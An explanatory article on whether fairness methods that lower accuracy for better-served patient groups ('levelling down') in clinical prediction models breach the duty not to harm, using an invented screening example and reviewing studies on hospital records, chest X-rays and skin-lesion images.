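# Levelling Down in Healthcare AI: Can Lowering One Group's Accuracy for Fairness Violate Non-Maleficence?

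## What does it mean to level down a clinical prediction model?

A clinical prediction model estimates how likely a patient is to have or develop a disease. Doctors use such models to decide who gets a scan, a biopsy or a referral. Many work better for some groups of patients than for others. In *Addressing fairness in artificial intelligence for medical imaging*, Ricci Lara, Echeveste and Ferrante (2022) cite a system for diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, that was 73% accurate for light-skinned patients and 60.5% accurate for dark-skinned patients after training on badly unbalanced data.

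Developers can close a gap like that by improving the model for the patients it serves worse or by degrading it for the patients it serves better. Political philosophers have long debated the second course under the name levelling down, usually with welfare or income in mind, and researchers on fair machine learning have borrowed the term. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, apply it where developers achieve fairness by degrading a model for everyone, or by cutting its performance for better-served groups to the level of the worst-served group. In medicine, a drop in accuracy can mean an undetected tumour, so levelling down a model raises the question of whether doing so breaks the duty not to harm patients.

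### From a risk score to a decision

Most clinical models produce a probability, and clinicians need a threshold, the risk at which they act, to turn it into a decision. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons often use a threshold of 10%. Women whose estimated risk is at least 10% are candidates for advanced surgery, while those below 10% have a more conservative operation.

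Some patients above the line have the disease (true positives) and some do not (false positives, or false alarms). Below the line are the healthy patients whom the model correctly left alone (true negatives) and the sick ones it missed (false negatives). Two measures summarise these counts:

- Sensitivity = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives), the share of people with the disease whom the model flags.
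- Specificity = true negatives ÷ (true negatives + false positives), the share of people without the disease whom it leaves unflagged.

Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity, and raising it does the reverse. Developers need a better model to improve both at once.

Choosing a threshold also means judging how bad each error is. A risk of 10% means odds of one to nine, so a surgeon who operates at 10% accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each cancer treated. At 5% the figure is 19. In general, a threshold of *t* means accepting up to (1 − *t*)/*t* false alarms per case found. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) explains that a doctor who orders a prostate biopsy at 10% risk is treating a missed high-grade cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

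A false alarm in cancer screening causes worry and further tests, some of them invasive, but a missed cancer falsely reassures the patient, who may then ignore symptoms until the disease is harder to treat. The public also considers missed cancers worse. Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, asked 1,018 UK adults to choose between hypothetical screening programmes, and each additional missed cancer put respondents off about as much as ten additional false alarms. Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, found a much higher ratio for bowel cancer. Their participants would accept a median of 2,250 extra false alarms for one extra cancer found, and a quarter of them accepted every number the researchers offered.

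Much of the gap between ten and 2,250 probably comes from study design, since Boone's participants weighed only missed cancers and false alarms, while Dennison's also weighed deaths and unnecessary treatment. The evidence that a missed cancer is usually worse than a false alarm is much stronger than the evidence for how much worse. The difference depends on the disease and on what happens after a patient is flagged, and in particular cases a missed cancer may not be worse at all. Prostate biopsy carries a risk of sepsis, while a skin biopsy is a minor procedure, and some low-grade prostate cancers would never have hurt the patient, so finding them does little good.

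### Parity

Fairness researchers compare these measures across groups and often require them to be equal, which is called a parity requirement. Demographic parity, which requires the model to flag the same share of each group, is a poor choice when disease rates differ between groups. Ricci Lara and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of 20 patients, where eight people in one group and four in the other are ill. A perfect model flags 40% of the first group and 20% of the second, so it fails demographic parity.

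Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two requirements that a perfect model always meets. Equal opportunity requires equal sensitivity, meaning the model must be as likely to flag a sick person in group A as a sick person in group B. Equalised odds requires equal specificity as well. They wanted to penalise models that perform well only on the majority, and so push developers towards better data.

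Neither requirement sets the level at which the groups must be equal. As Hardt and colleagues point out, a model that flags nobody satisfies equalised odds, because its sensitivity is zero for everyone. Groups can be equal whether the model finds every cancer or none, so a model can achieve parity by finding fewer cancers in the group it served better, which is levelling down.

### An invented screening programme

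In this invented example, a clinic screens two groups of 10,000 people for cancer, and 100 people in each group have the disease. The clinic scans everyone a model scores above a single threshold, but the model's scores for group B are less reliable and often too low. The model finds 90 of the cancers in group A and 80 in group B. It also raises 990 false alarms among the 9,900 healthy people in each group, so its specificity is 90% for both. Clinicians working without the model would find 75 cancers in each group.

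The clinic wants the two sensitivities to match. It has six ways to get there.

| Alternative | Cancers found in A | Cancers found in B | Missed in total | What produces the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 90 | 80 | 30 | No change |
| Mixed change | 85 | 85 | 30 | A lower threshold for B; separately, a higher one for A |
| Linked trade | 85 | 85 | 30 | Scan appointments move from A to B |
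| Pure levelling down | 80 | 80 | 40 | A higher threshold for A only |
| Joint loss | 78 | 78 | 44 | A retrained model that is worse for both groups |
| Withholding the model | 75 | 75 | 50 | Clinicians work alone |
| Levelling up | 90 | 90 | 20 | A lower threshold for B only, with more false alarms there |

In pure levelling down, the clinic raises group A's threshold until ten people in that group whose cancers it would have caught are reassured instead of scanned. Group B's results don't change. The higher threshold also spares some healthy people in group A an unnecessary scan, but the clinic had already weighed that benefit when it chose the original threshold and decided that the scans were worth it.

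With joint loss, the clinic retrains the model under a fairness constraint, and the new model performs worse for both groups. Group A loses twelve detected cancers and group B loses two, so the patients the constraint was meant to help end up worse off. Even a simple method can produce this result. Ferrante and Echeveste (2024), in *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications*, point out that replacing some of a model's predictions with coin tosses will shrink the gap between groups. If the clinic replaces a share *q* of the predictions, a group's sensitivity changes from *s* to (1 − *q*)*s* + *q*/2, and the gap between the groups shrinks by the factor 1 − *q*. If it replaces half of them, it finds 70 cancers in group A and 65 in group B, which reduces the gap from ten to five. If it replaces all of them, the gap disappears, but the clinic finds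 only 50 cancers in each group and sends 4,950 healthy people from each for a scan.

Real fairness methods can also level a model down. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) tested a method that adjusts thresholds and found that an audit could record a genuine gain in fairness while the model got worse for everyone.

The mixed change follows a lung-cancer example that Mittelstadt and colleagues imagine, in which a model underestimates the risk of Black patients. Its developers first move some of the least certain "low risk" predictions for Black patients to "high risk". This catches more cancers but causes more false alarms, and they stop where further gains would reduce accuracy too much. They can then also move some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk" until the two groups' sensitivities are equal. In the invented clinic, the lower threshold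 for group B raises its sensitivity from 80 to 85, whatever the clinic does with group A. The clinic could have stopped at 90/85, but it lowered group A's sensitivity to 85 to make the groups equal. Fairness algorithms often settle on such solutions because of how they balance equality against overall accuracy. The total of missed cancers stays at 30, as it was before the change, so a manager who watched only the total would notice nothing.

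Now suppose the clinic has a fixed number of scan appointments, all of them full. Lowering the threshold for group B flags more people, and the clinic can scan them only by raising group A's threshold to free appointments. The clinic then detects five more cancers in group B and five fewer in group A, and this time 90/85 was not possible. This is a linked trade, in which group A's loss makes group B's gain possible. One can still object to it, perhaps because patients in group A never agreed to give up their places.

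Levelling up leaves group A's threshold unchanged and lowers group B's until the model finds 90 cancers there. Suppose this causes 300 extra false alarms in group B, or 30 for each extra cancer found. That trade-off is poor by the weights Dennison and colleagues estimated, but excellent by those of Boone's participants. It also requires 310 more scans, which a clinic without spare appointments can offer only by taking them from other patients. Whether levelling up is possible may therefore depend on the scanning budget, which a hospital can sometimes change.

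Withholding the model gives perfect equality too, at the level clinicians reach alone. It is the worst of the six for both groups.

### Two outcomes with the same numbers

All six alternatives bring the gap in sensitivity to zero, so an audit that reported only the gap would rate 90/90 and 75/75 the same. Mittelstadt and colleagues criticise researchers in the field for reducing at least two results, one per group, to a single difference, which hides whose results got worse. Ferrante and Echeveste advise researchers to publish each group's performance beside the gap. That advice is sound, and following it would make pure levelling down, joint loss and withholding easy to see.

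It would not distinguish the mixed change from the linked trade. Both give 85/85, and we can suppose they also produce the same false alarms. Hardt and colleagues call a fairness measure "oblivious" if it depends only on the joint statistics of the prediction, the true outcome and group membership. Equal opportunity and equalised odds are both oblivious. Because the two changes have identical statistics, every oblivious measure must give them the same value. Hardt and colleagues also proved that an oblivious test can fail to distinguish cases with different underlying structure, even when people might judge their fairness differently.

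The two differ in whether group A's loss caused group B's gain. To tell them apart, an auditor has to ask how many cancers the model would have found in group B if it had still found 90 in group A. If it would still have found 85, the five extra cancers missed in group A helped no one. If it would have found only 80, missing those five made it possible to find five more in group B. The auditor can't answer this from the results alone, and also needs to know how many appointments the clinic had and which other thresholds or models it could have used.

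Mittelstadt and colleagues are concerned with losses to the better-served group that are "not causally linked" to improvements for the worse-served one. Levelling down in this stricter sense means reducing inequality by making the better-off worse off, with no resulting gain for the worse-off. Pure levelling down fits this definition, and so does group A's loss in the mixed change, even though group B improved at the same time. Joint loss is a more severe form because group B loses as well. A linked trade falls outside the definition and raises the older, more familiar problem of whether one may harm some patients to help others.

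### The duty not to harm

Non-maleficence is the principle of medical ethics that one must not harm others without justification. In their chapter *Nonmaleficence and Negative Constraints*, DeGrazia and Millum treat it as a pro tanto reason, meaning that it always counts against a harmful act, but sufficiently important opposing reasons can outweigh it.

Ricci Lara and colleagues wrote that when a fairness method lowers performance for every subgroup, the drop "could be interpreted to violate" non-maleficence. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) states without qualification that sacrificing accuracy for fairness in healthcare violates both non-maleficence and beneficence, the principle that one should do good for patients.

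The flat version does not distinguish a linked trade from a loss that helps nobody, or allow that equality may itself be a reason that can outweigh a harm. In the hypothetical clinic, pure levelling down means that 80 of group A's 100 cancers are found, ten fewer than the model could find but five more than doctors would have found without it. The flat version must also explain whether the clinic has harmed these patients and, if so, whether the gain in equality can justify that harm.

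## Why do methods for enforcing fairness lower accuracy?

Equalised odds requires two groups to have the same sensitivity and specificity but does not set how high either must be. A model can therefore satisfy it by flagging nobody, by flagging patients at random, or by flagging everybody, which gives both groups a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. Mittelstadt and colleagues call most group fairness measures "underspecified" for this reason. Demographic parity likewise allows any share of positive decisions, as long as it is the same in both groups.

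To choose the value, developers take the models whose gap is small enough and pick the one with the highest overall accuracy or the best score on a related measure. Researchers rank fairness methods by how much accuracy each keeps at a given level of fairness. But overall accuracy is an average over all patients, so a mistake counts the same whichever group it falls in. This procedure therefore doesn't prevent results from getting worse for the better-served group, or even for the worse-served group.

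### Why both groups move

Suppose a clinic scans everyone whose estimated risk of cancer is at least 10%, and the estimates are correct, so one in ten people scored at 10% has the disease. The clinic then treats finding one cancer as worth ten scans. It now raises the threshold for group A, where 100 people have risks between 10% and 11%, another 100 between 11% and 12%, and so on.

| New threshold for A | People no longer scanned | Cancers missed | Value of scans saved, in cancers | Net loss, in cancers |
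|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 100 | 10.5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 12% | 200 | 22 | 20 | 2 |
| 13% | 300 | 34.5 | 30 | 4.5 |

By the clinic's own reckoning, scanning people just above the threshold is only slightly better than not scanning them, so leaving them out does almost no harm. Raising the threshold further excludes people who needed the scan more. Doubling the shift doubles both the number of people affected and their average loss, so the net loss grows with the square of the shift. If there are *f* people per unit of risk and the threshold moves by *δ*, the change affects *fδ* people at an average loss of *δ*/2 each, or *fδ*²/2 in total. Lowering the threshold has the same effect, because the clinic then scans people whose risk is slightly too low to justify it.

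The number of missed cancers rises almost linearly with the threshold, so the net loss, which grows roughly with the square of the change in threshold, also grows roughly with the square of the change in sensitivity. Suppose the net loss in each group equals the square of the number of points by which sensitivity moves. Closing a ten-point gap by raising group B alone produces a loss of 10² = 100 units. Raising B by five points and lowering A by five produces a loss of 5² + 5² = 50. The tenth point gained in B adds 19 units (100 − 81), while the first point taken from A adds one. A method that minimises the total loss will therefore always lower group A's sensitivity.

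How much enforcing fairness lowers the score of the better-served group, A, depends on the sizes of the groups. If the added loss is *a* times the square of the change in A's score plus *b* times the square of the change in B's, closing a gap of *g* points with the least added loss lowers A by *gb*/(*a* + *b*). Losses add up over patients, so a group with nine times as many patients has a coefficient about nine times as large. With a 10-point gap and that ratio, A drops about one point and B rises about nine if A is the larger group, but A drops about nine and B rises about one if A is the smaller. Enforcing fairness therefore lowers scores most for small groups that the model serves well.

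Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, proved the underlying result for decisions about which defendants to detain before trial. In their model, detaining someone with probability *p* of committing a violent crime is worth *p* − *c*, where *c* is the cost of detention. Without a fairness constraint, the best rule detains everyone whose *p* exceeds *c*, whatever their race. If courts must detain the same share of each group, or the same share of those in each group who would not have offended, the best rule generally needs a different threshold for each group. The proof relies on each extra detainee being less risky than the last, which is also why the losses in the table accelerate.

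The researchers then measured the loss using the records of 3,377 defendants from Broward County, Florida. A single threshold that detained 30% of defendants overall detained 40% of the black defendants and 18% of the white ones. Equalising those shares led to an estimated 9% increase in violent crime by released defendants, and 17% of the people detained were low-risk defendants whom the single threshold would have released. Because the total stayed at 30%, each of these low-risk defendants took the place of a high-risk one.

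*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) gives a medical example. At a risk threshold of 1.5%, doctors would screen 76% of White patients for diabetes, 88% of Black patients, 90% of Hispanic patients and 93% of Asian patients. Screening every group at the same rate, such as the overall 85%, would leave some members of every group worse off, because doctors would screen some White patients whose risk is too low to warrant it and skip some patients in the other three groups whose risk is high enough.

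Mittelstadt and colleagues attribute levelling down to the predictions a model is least sure about, which are those for people near the threshold. Flipping these predictions can change a group's sensitivity a great deal and overall accuracy very little, so the solution that loses the least accuracy flips them in both groups. Levelling up would mean flipping predictions that are more likely to be correct. They also ran tutorial code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on standard datasets about income and credit. Fairlearn lowered the better-served group's results under all three parity requirements they tried, as did the IBM example they reported.

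Fairness methods can shift the effective decision threshold differently for each group even when the model has no access to group membership. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) examined a method that learned to predict income without this information. As the gap between groups narrowed, the effective threshold fell for one group and rose for the other. This can happen because other facts about a person can reveal their group well enough.

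A small shift in a model's decision threshold does little harm only if the threshold was right to begin with, and in clinical models it often isn't. Developers who maximise plain accuracy count a missed cancer and a false alarm as equal mistakes, which puts the threshold at 50%. By that measure, not scanning a patient with a 51% risk lowers the expected number of correct predictions by only 0.02. But a clinic that scans patients at 10% risk treats a scan as a tenth as bad as a missed cancer. For that clinic, the same decision does as much harm as missing 0.41 of a cancer (0.51 missed, less 0.1 for the scan avoided). A fairness algorithm that measures plain accuracy can therefore make changes that barely lower its accuracy but seriously harm patients.

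The risk estimates must also be correct for both groups. In the invented screening programme, group B's scores were often too low, so a score of 10% meant a higher risk in that group. Lowering B's threshold corrects that mistake, and the first reductions bring a net gain, so the clinic has reason to make them even if it cares nothing about equality.

Group A does worse because the method measures fairness as a gap between groups. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) compares a penalty on the gap with a "Rawlsian" penalty, named after the philosopher John Rawls, which depends on how the worse-off group fares. Increasing the weight on the Rawlsian penalty never lowers either group's acceptance rate, but increasing the weight on the gap penalty can lower the advantaged group's rate. The result assumes that acceptance never leaves a person worse off than rejection, which is doubtful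 when acceptance means a biopsy or a course of treatment.

### Networks that memorise their training data

All this assumes that the fairness method has a reasonable measurement of the gap, which it often lacks with large neural networks. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, show why by splitting each group's error into three parts. To define these parts, they consider training the same network many times, each time on a different sample of people, and noting its most common answer for each new image.

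- Noise (*N*) is the error that even the best possible prediction would make, because people with identical images can have different labels.
- Bias (*B*) is the error in the network's most common answer, compared with the best possible one.
- Variance (*V*) is the extra error that arises because a particular network departs from the most common answer, owing to the sample it was trained on.

The gap between the groups is then |(*N*_A + *B*_A + *V*_A) − (*N*_B + *B*_B + *V*_B)|.

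A model with only a few variables can't fit even its training data well. Noise and bias make up most of its error, and both show up in the training data. If developers balance the two groups' errors on that data, the balance will roughly carry over to new patients. Many fairness methods were first developed for models like these.

A large image network can fit its training set perfectly, even with randomly shuffled labels, so its bias is close to zero. Noise is also zero because most image datasets record only one label per image and so contain no disagreement. This leaves only |*V*_A − *V*_B|, the difference between the network's errors on new people from groups A and B.

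Suppose a network trains on 1,000 cancers from group A and 100 from group B, and learns to recognise all of them. Its sensitivity on the training data is then 100% for both groups, but on new patients it finds 90% of the cancers in A and 80% in B. A penalty proportional to the gap in training sensitivity is zero, so it gives the network no information about which group it serves worse. If the constraint still affects training, for instance by making the network's updates noisier, it can only add error. Random error narrows the gap, as Ferrante and Echeveste's coin tosses do, because it lowers sensitivity more in the group where sensitivity was higher.

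Zietlow and colleagues offer noisy updates and unsuitable synthetic images only as possible explanations for how particular methods behave. In *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022) observed a fairness penalty lose its effect. They used pictures of birds and celebrities to test MinDiff, a method in the TensorFlow toolkit that penalises differences between the groups' scores. It narrowed the gap in small networks. Once a network was large enough to fit the training data, the training gap fell to zero and MinDiff did almost nothing.

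MinDiff worked again when the researchers kept the network from fitting the data perfectly, for example by stopping training early. They judged success by overall error on new images while holding the gap in sensitivity to ten points or less, a measure that does not show which group lost accuracy to achieve the improvement. Zietlow and colleagues list early stopping among the ways to narrow a gap by making a model worse, so the fix that restored MinDiff may itself be a form of levelling down.

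The argument has limits that matter in medicine. It does not cover demographic parity, because even a perfect model can flag two groups at different rates. The noise is also no longer zero if several radiologists read the same image and disagree, and Zietlow and colleagues accept that a constraint on the training data might help in that case.

One study tested existing fairness methods on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with men and women as the two groups. The methods included oversampling, penalties on the gap between groups and added synthetic images. All of them lowered accuracy for both groups and all but one lowered sensitivity, although most improved the standard fairness measures. The study also introduced a method that generates new training faces by blending similar ones. With 10,000 training images, this method raised the worse-served group's accuracy slightly, from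 85.68% to 85.91%, while the gap in sensitivity widened from 23.2 to 24.7 points. A developer who judged methods by that gap would have rejected it. In the main comparison, the new method also lowered sensitivity, which would be a drawback in cancer screening.

### The frontier of what two groups can have

A graph with group A's results on one axis and group B's on the other shows each available model as a point. A model is on the Pareto frontier if no other available model serves one group better without serving the other worse. If a model is inside the frontier, at least one group could do better without the other doing worse. In Zietlow and colleagues' diagram, a model on the frontier and a model well inside it have the same gap between the two groups' results.

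The hypothetical screening programme had six ways to equalise sensitivity, and their positions on the chart depend on whether the clinic has spare scan appointments. The table is for a clinic that would accept more than 30 false alarms to find one more cancer, because levelling up produces 30 for each extra cancer found.

| Alternative | Cancers found, A/B | With spare appointments | With a fixed number of appointments |
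|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 90/80 | Inside | On the frontier |
| Mixed change | 85/85 | Inside | Becomes the linked trade |
| Linked trade | 85/85 | Inside, and needless | On the frontier |
| Pure levelling down | 80/80 | Inside | Inside |
| Joint loss | 78/78 | Inside | Inside |
| Withholding the model | 75/75 | Inside | Inside |
| Levelling up | 90/90 | On the frontier | Out of reach |

Dennison and colleagues estimated from the public's choices that people would accept only ten false alarms per cancer. For a clinic with that limit, lowering group B's threshold would harm the group on balance, and levelling up would fall inside the frontier on the clinic's chart.

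When the clinic has spare appointments, the frontier is a single corner, because nothing it does to group A affects group B. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021) proved a general version of this in *Algorithm Design*. When a model can use group membership, the achievable pairs of error rates form a rectangle, and one corner gives both groups their lowest error. From that corner, the only efficient way to narrow the gap is to keep the worse-served group at its lowest error and raise the better-served group's error, which is pure levelling down. The groups face a real trade-off only when something links them, such as a shared budget or a model that cannot use group membership.

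Accuracy can fall further if the model cannot tell the groups apart. Liang and colleagues give the example of a test with two possible results that is more informative for one group than for the other. Following the test is the most accurate rule for both groups, with error rates of 25% for the first and 33% for the second. A clinic that doesn't know which group each patient belongs to can equalise these rates only by ignoring the test, which raises both to 50%. If it does know, it can ignore the test for a third of the first group, which raises that group's error rate to 33% and leaves the second group's unchanged.

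Liang and colleagues call such data group-skewed, meaning that one group has lower error even under the model that is best for the other. Narrowing the gap further can require raising both groups' errors, but only when the data are group-skewed. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 31% of subjects chose more equal payoffs that left everyone with less, though this does not settle whether anyone should want to narrow the gap this way.

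Wilms and Heitz instead plot the decision maker's benefit against a fairness score, such as the gap between groups. They prove that every rule on the resulting frontier uses a threshold for each group, and that some of these thresholds are reversed, accepting people below a certain probability and refusing people above it. In one of their examples, a decision brings a benefit of 1 to people who have the condition and a harm of 1 to people who don't, which they note could describe a treatment that saves the sick but has severe side effects for the healthy.

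Read that way, the example starts by treating everyone whose risk is above 33%. To narrow the gap, the rules on the frontier raise one group's threshold to 42% and lower the other's until everyone in that second group gets the treatment, including people who almost certainly don't need it. To narrow the gap further, they withhold the treatment from the second group's sickest members. Both changes to the second group reduce its average benefit, since treatment helps on average only when the risk is above 50%.

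These rules are optimal on Wilms and Heitz's chart because one of its two axes measures the gap between the groups, and a smaller gap counts as better. If the axes instead showed each group's results, the rules would lie inside the frontier. A fair model described as "Pareto-optimal" may therefore involve levelling down, depending on what the axes measure.

### When parity makes the loss unavoidable

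Sometimes the available data predict a disease less well in one group, even with the best possible model. Whether the other group must then lose accuracy depends on which kind of parity the clinic demands. Equal opportunity requires the model to detect the same share of true cases in each group. The clinic can always achieve this by lowering the threshold for the group with worse predictions, if it accepts the extra false alarms and can do the scans. Equalised odds also requires equal false alarm rates, so the clinic can meet it only by making predictions less accurate for the other group.

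In the invented programme, the model finds 90 of group A's cancers at a false-alarm rate of 10%. In group B it finds 80 at that rate, and needs a rate of 13% to find 90. If the clinic equalises at 80 cancers and 10%, it misses ten more cancers in group A. If it equalises at 90 cancers and 13%, it must replace some of the model's decisions in group A with random ones, and about 300 more healthy people there have scans that find no extra cancers. Either way, group A's loss does not help group B. Hardt and colleagues showed that, at each false-alarm rate, equalised odds allows only the lower of the two groups' sensitivities. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) finds that adjusting a finished model in this way gives results no better than the weakest group's, and often worse.

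A loss for group B is much harder to excuse. Liang and colleagues showed that a model that can use group membership never has to raise the worse-served group's error to narrow a gap in error rates. If a fairness method raises that error anyway, as the methods tested on celebrity faces did, the method is causing the loss.

A hospital can check for such losses with little extra work by training an ordinary model and trying different thresholds for each group. Wilms and Heitz did this on the income data from 40,222 people, with 100 thresholds per group, or 10,000 pairs. The best pairs clearly beat the specialised fairness method, even when both approaches aimed only for accuracy. If a pair of thresholds serves both groups better than a fairness method does, the method's loss was avoidable. Even if no pair does, the loss may have been avoidable, because thresholds only change the decisions made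 from the model's scores, and better data might have produced better scores.

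## How often does this happen with medical data, and how much accuracy is lost?

In early studies of fairness methods on hospital records and medical images, almost every group lost accuracy. Later results are more mixed, and a few methods have improved accuracy for both groups.

### Hospital records and chest X-rays

Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, used three databases: the records of 198,644 patients at Stanford's hospitals, insurance claims for about eight million US patients, and the intensive-care records of 26,170 patients at a Boston hospital. Their models predicted outcomes such as death in hospital, a stay of a week or more, and readmission within 30 days. They paired each outcome with race, sex and age, where the database recorded them, which gave 25 combinations.

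For each combination they trained an ordinary neural network, and then a series of networks that minimised

prediction error + λ × *R*

where *R* measures how much the model's scores differ between groups and λ sets how heavily that difference counts. They used six versions of *R*, two each for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds, and ten values of λ between 0.001 and 10.

One of their main measures was AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging patients, so a method can't raise a group's AUROC just by flagging more of its members.

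With few exceptions, a heavier penalty for violating equal opportunity or equalised odds steadily lowered performance in every group. It also tended to make the risk estimates less accurate, so that a predicted risk of 10% no longer meant that one patient in ten would have the outcome. Occasionally the penalty increased the inequality it was meant to reduce. When the researchers penalised unequal sensitivity between men and women in the readmission model, the measured inequality rose from 0.0056 to 0.0069 at the highest penalty weight, λ.

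Penalties for violating demographic parity had more varied effects. Some changed performance very little, and a few improved it for one or more groups. In the Stanford readmission model, AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.69 for Black patients, the group the model served worst. Only 7,813 of the Stanford patients were Black, and the penalty may have helped by stopping the network from learning quirks of a small sample, though the experiment did not test this. Pfohl and colleagues also warn that adding a penalty may exaggerate the losses compared with methods that impose parity as a strict constraint.

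Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, ran a similar test on X-rays from two public collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. They trained networks to recognise collapsed lungs, fractures and X-rays with nothing wrong. They compared ordinary training with two simple variants, four methods that aim at equalised odds, and three that try to improve results for the worst-served group.

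They then increased the weight on three of the equalised-odds penalties and measured the effect on each racial and ethnic group. At large weights the gaps in sensitivity and specificity disappeared, but no group got a better model. When a group's sensitivity rose, its specificity fell correspondingly, and AUROC dropped sharply. Zietlow and colleagues found much the same with photographs of faces that year.

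None of the methods beat simple data balancing for the worst-served group. Balancing shows the network images from smaller groups more often, so that every group counts equally in training. Two of the three methods designed for the worst-served group seemed to produce worse models than balancing. The researchers chose each method's settings to maximize the worst-served group's AUROC, and this selected weak penalties that barely narrowed the gaps, so a developer who cared only about the worst-served patients would have turned the fairness penalty almost off.

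### Comparing each group with a well-trained ordinary model

Neither study shows that the losses are inevitable, because better methods might avoid them. Comparisons can also make a fairness method look too good if the ordinary model was carelessly trained. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* addresses both problems with a benchmark called NH-Fair, which used more than 10,000 hours of computing on high-end chips to search for the best settings for each method on each dataset.

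They judge a method by whether it harms any group. A new model *h* passes if, for every group *a*,

E[*R*(*h*(*X*), *Y*) | *A* = *a*] ≤ E[*R*(*h*₀(*X*), *Y*) | *A* = *a*]

Here *X* is the image, *Y* the correct answer and *A* the patient's group. *R* is now the size of the model's error, E is the average over patients, and *h*₀ is the ordinary model, which developers train to minimise average error with no fairness requirement. In words, no group's average error may be higher than under the ordinary model.

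The choice of *h*₀ matters a great deal. The researchers trained many ordinary models and noted the best result that each group achieved under any of them. They then chose the model that came closest to giving both groups their best result at once. Comparing a fairness method with this model places it in one of four zones:

- Optimal: both groups do better.
- Sub-optimal: the worse-served group gains and the better-served group loses.
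- Degradation: both groups lose.
- Unwanted: the better-served group gains and the worse-served group loses.

Of the cases in the invented screening programme, joint loss falls in the Degradation zone. Pure levelling down lies on the border between Degradation and Sub-optimal because the worse-served group's results stay the same. The Sub-optimal zone contains both the linked trade and the mixed change, and group results alone aren't enough to distinguish them.

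Two of NH-Fair's seven datasets are medical, and in both the task is to recognise malignant skin lesions. HAM10000 has about 10,000 images, split into younger and older patients. Fitzpatrick17k has about 17,000 images, split into patients with lighter and darker skin. The table gives AUROC as a percentage for the worse-served and better-served groups, averaged over five runs. The better-served group's figure is the published worst-group result plus the published gap.

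| Method | HAM10000, worse/better | Fitzpatrick17k, worse/better |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, well tuned | 84.7/88.8 | 88.4/91.3 |
| Bias Mimicking (resamples the training data) | 86.5/89.5 | 89.9/92.3 |
| FSCL (teaches the network to represent a disease alike in all groups) | 85.9/89.6 | 89.8/92.0 |
| RandAugment (randomly distorts training images) | 84.7/89.7 | 90.2/92.7 |
| GapReg (penalises the gap) | 82.6/85.6 | 88.5/90.4 |
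| MCDP (penalises the gap) | 80.3/83.4 | 90.5/93.4 |

The researchers tested 13 methods. Four had a higher overall AUROC than the ordinary model on HAM10000, and nine did on Fitzpatrick17k. Two methods improved both groups on HAM10000 and ten did on Fitzpatrick17k, although some of those ten improved by less than 0.2 points, too little to mean much over five runs. Only Bias Mimicking and FSCL improved both groups and narrowed the gap on both datasets. RandAugment, which was not designed as a fairness method, came close, but on HAM10000 it left the worse-served group's performance unchanged and improved the other's, which widened the gap.

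Six methods lowered AUROC for both groups on HAM10000. GapReg reduced the gap between the groups from 4.1 points to 3.1, but lowered AUROC by 2.1 points for the worse-served group and 3.1 for the better-served one. MCDP left almost the same gap but lowered the worse-served group's AUROC by roughly twice as much. A third method also narrowed the gap, and the other three did not.

MCDP was the worst method for both groups on HAM10000 and the best for both on Fitzpatrick17k, so a hospital can't assume that a method which helped everyone in one published test will do the same for its own patients. Results often didn't carry over even within a dataset. For seven of the 13 methods, a model's zone on the images used to select it matched its zone on new images in three datasets or fewer.

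Across all seven datasets, most of which contain ordinary photographs, the researchers used new images to place 90 selected models in zones. They classed 29 as Optimal, 9 as Sub-optimal, 39 as Degradation and 13 as Unwanted. The selection procedure chose Optimal models whenever it could find them, which favours the methods. Even so, the most common result was that both groups did worse, and fewer than a third of the models helped both.

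### When one group gains and the other loses

Studies of tabular data (rows and columns of facts about people) often find a different pattern. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied eight fairness methods to 32 tasks, such as predicting income, reoffending or healthcare needs, and ran each of the 256 pairs of method and task 20 times. The table shows how many pairs produced a statistically significant change for the "privileged" group, which the data favoured, and for the "unprivileged" group.

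| Measure and group | Rose | No significant change | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, privileged | 19 | 107 | 130 |
| Sensitivity, unprivileged | 142 | 103 | 11 |
| False-alarm rate, privileged | 17 | 122 | 117 |
| False-alarm rate, unprivileged | 156 | 93 | 7 |

The privileged group's sensitivity fell by an average of 1.4 to 5.8 percentage points, depending on the method. In the most extreme case, it fell from 53.9% to 18.2%. The unprivileged group often gained a similar amount. For example, giving some people's records more weight in training lowered the privileged group's sensitivity by 5.8 points and raised the unprivileged group's by 5.5.

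Chen and colleagues call this a "zero-sum" pattern and contrast it with the levelling down that others had found in images. They suggest that the difference arises because their models, unlike large image networks, did not memorise the training data. The models' average training error was 9%, and the methods affected each group in the same way on training data as on new data.

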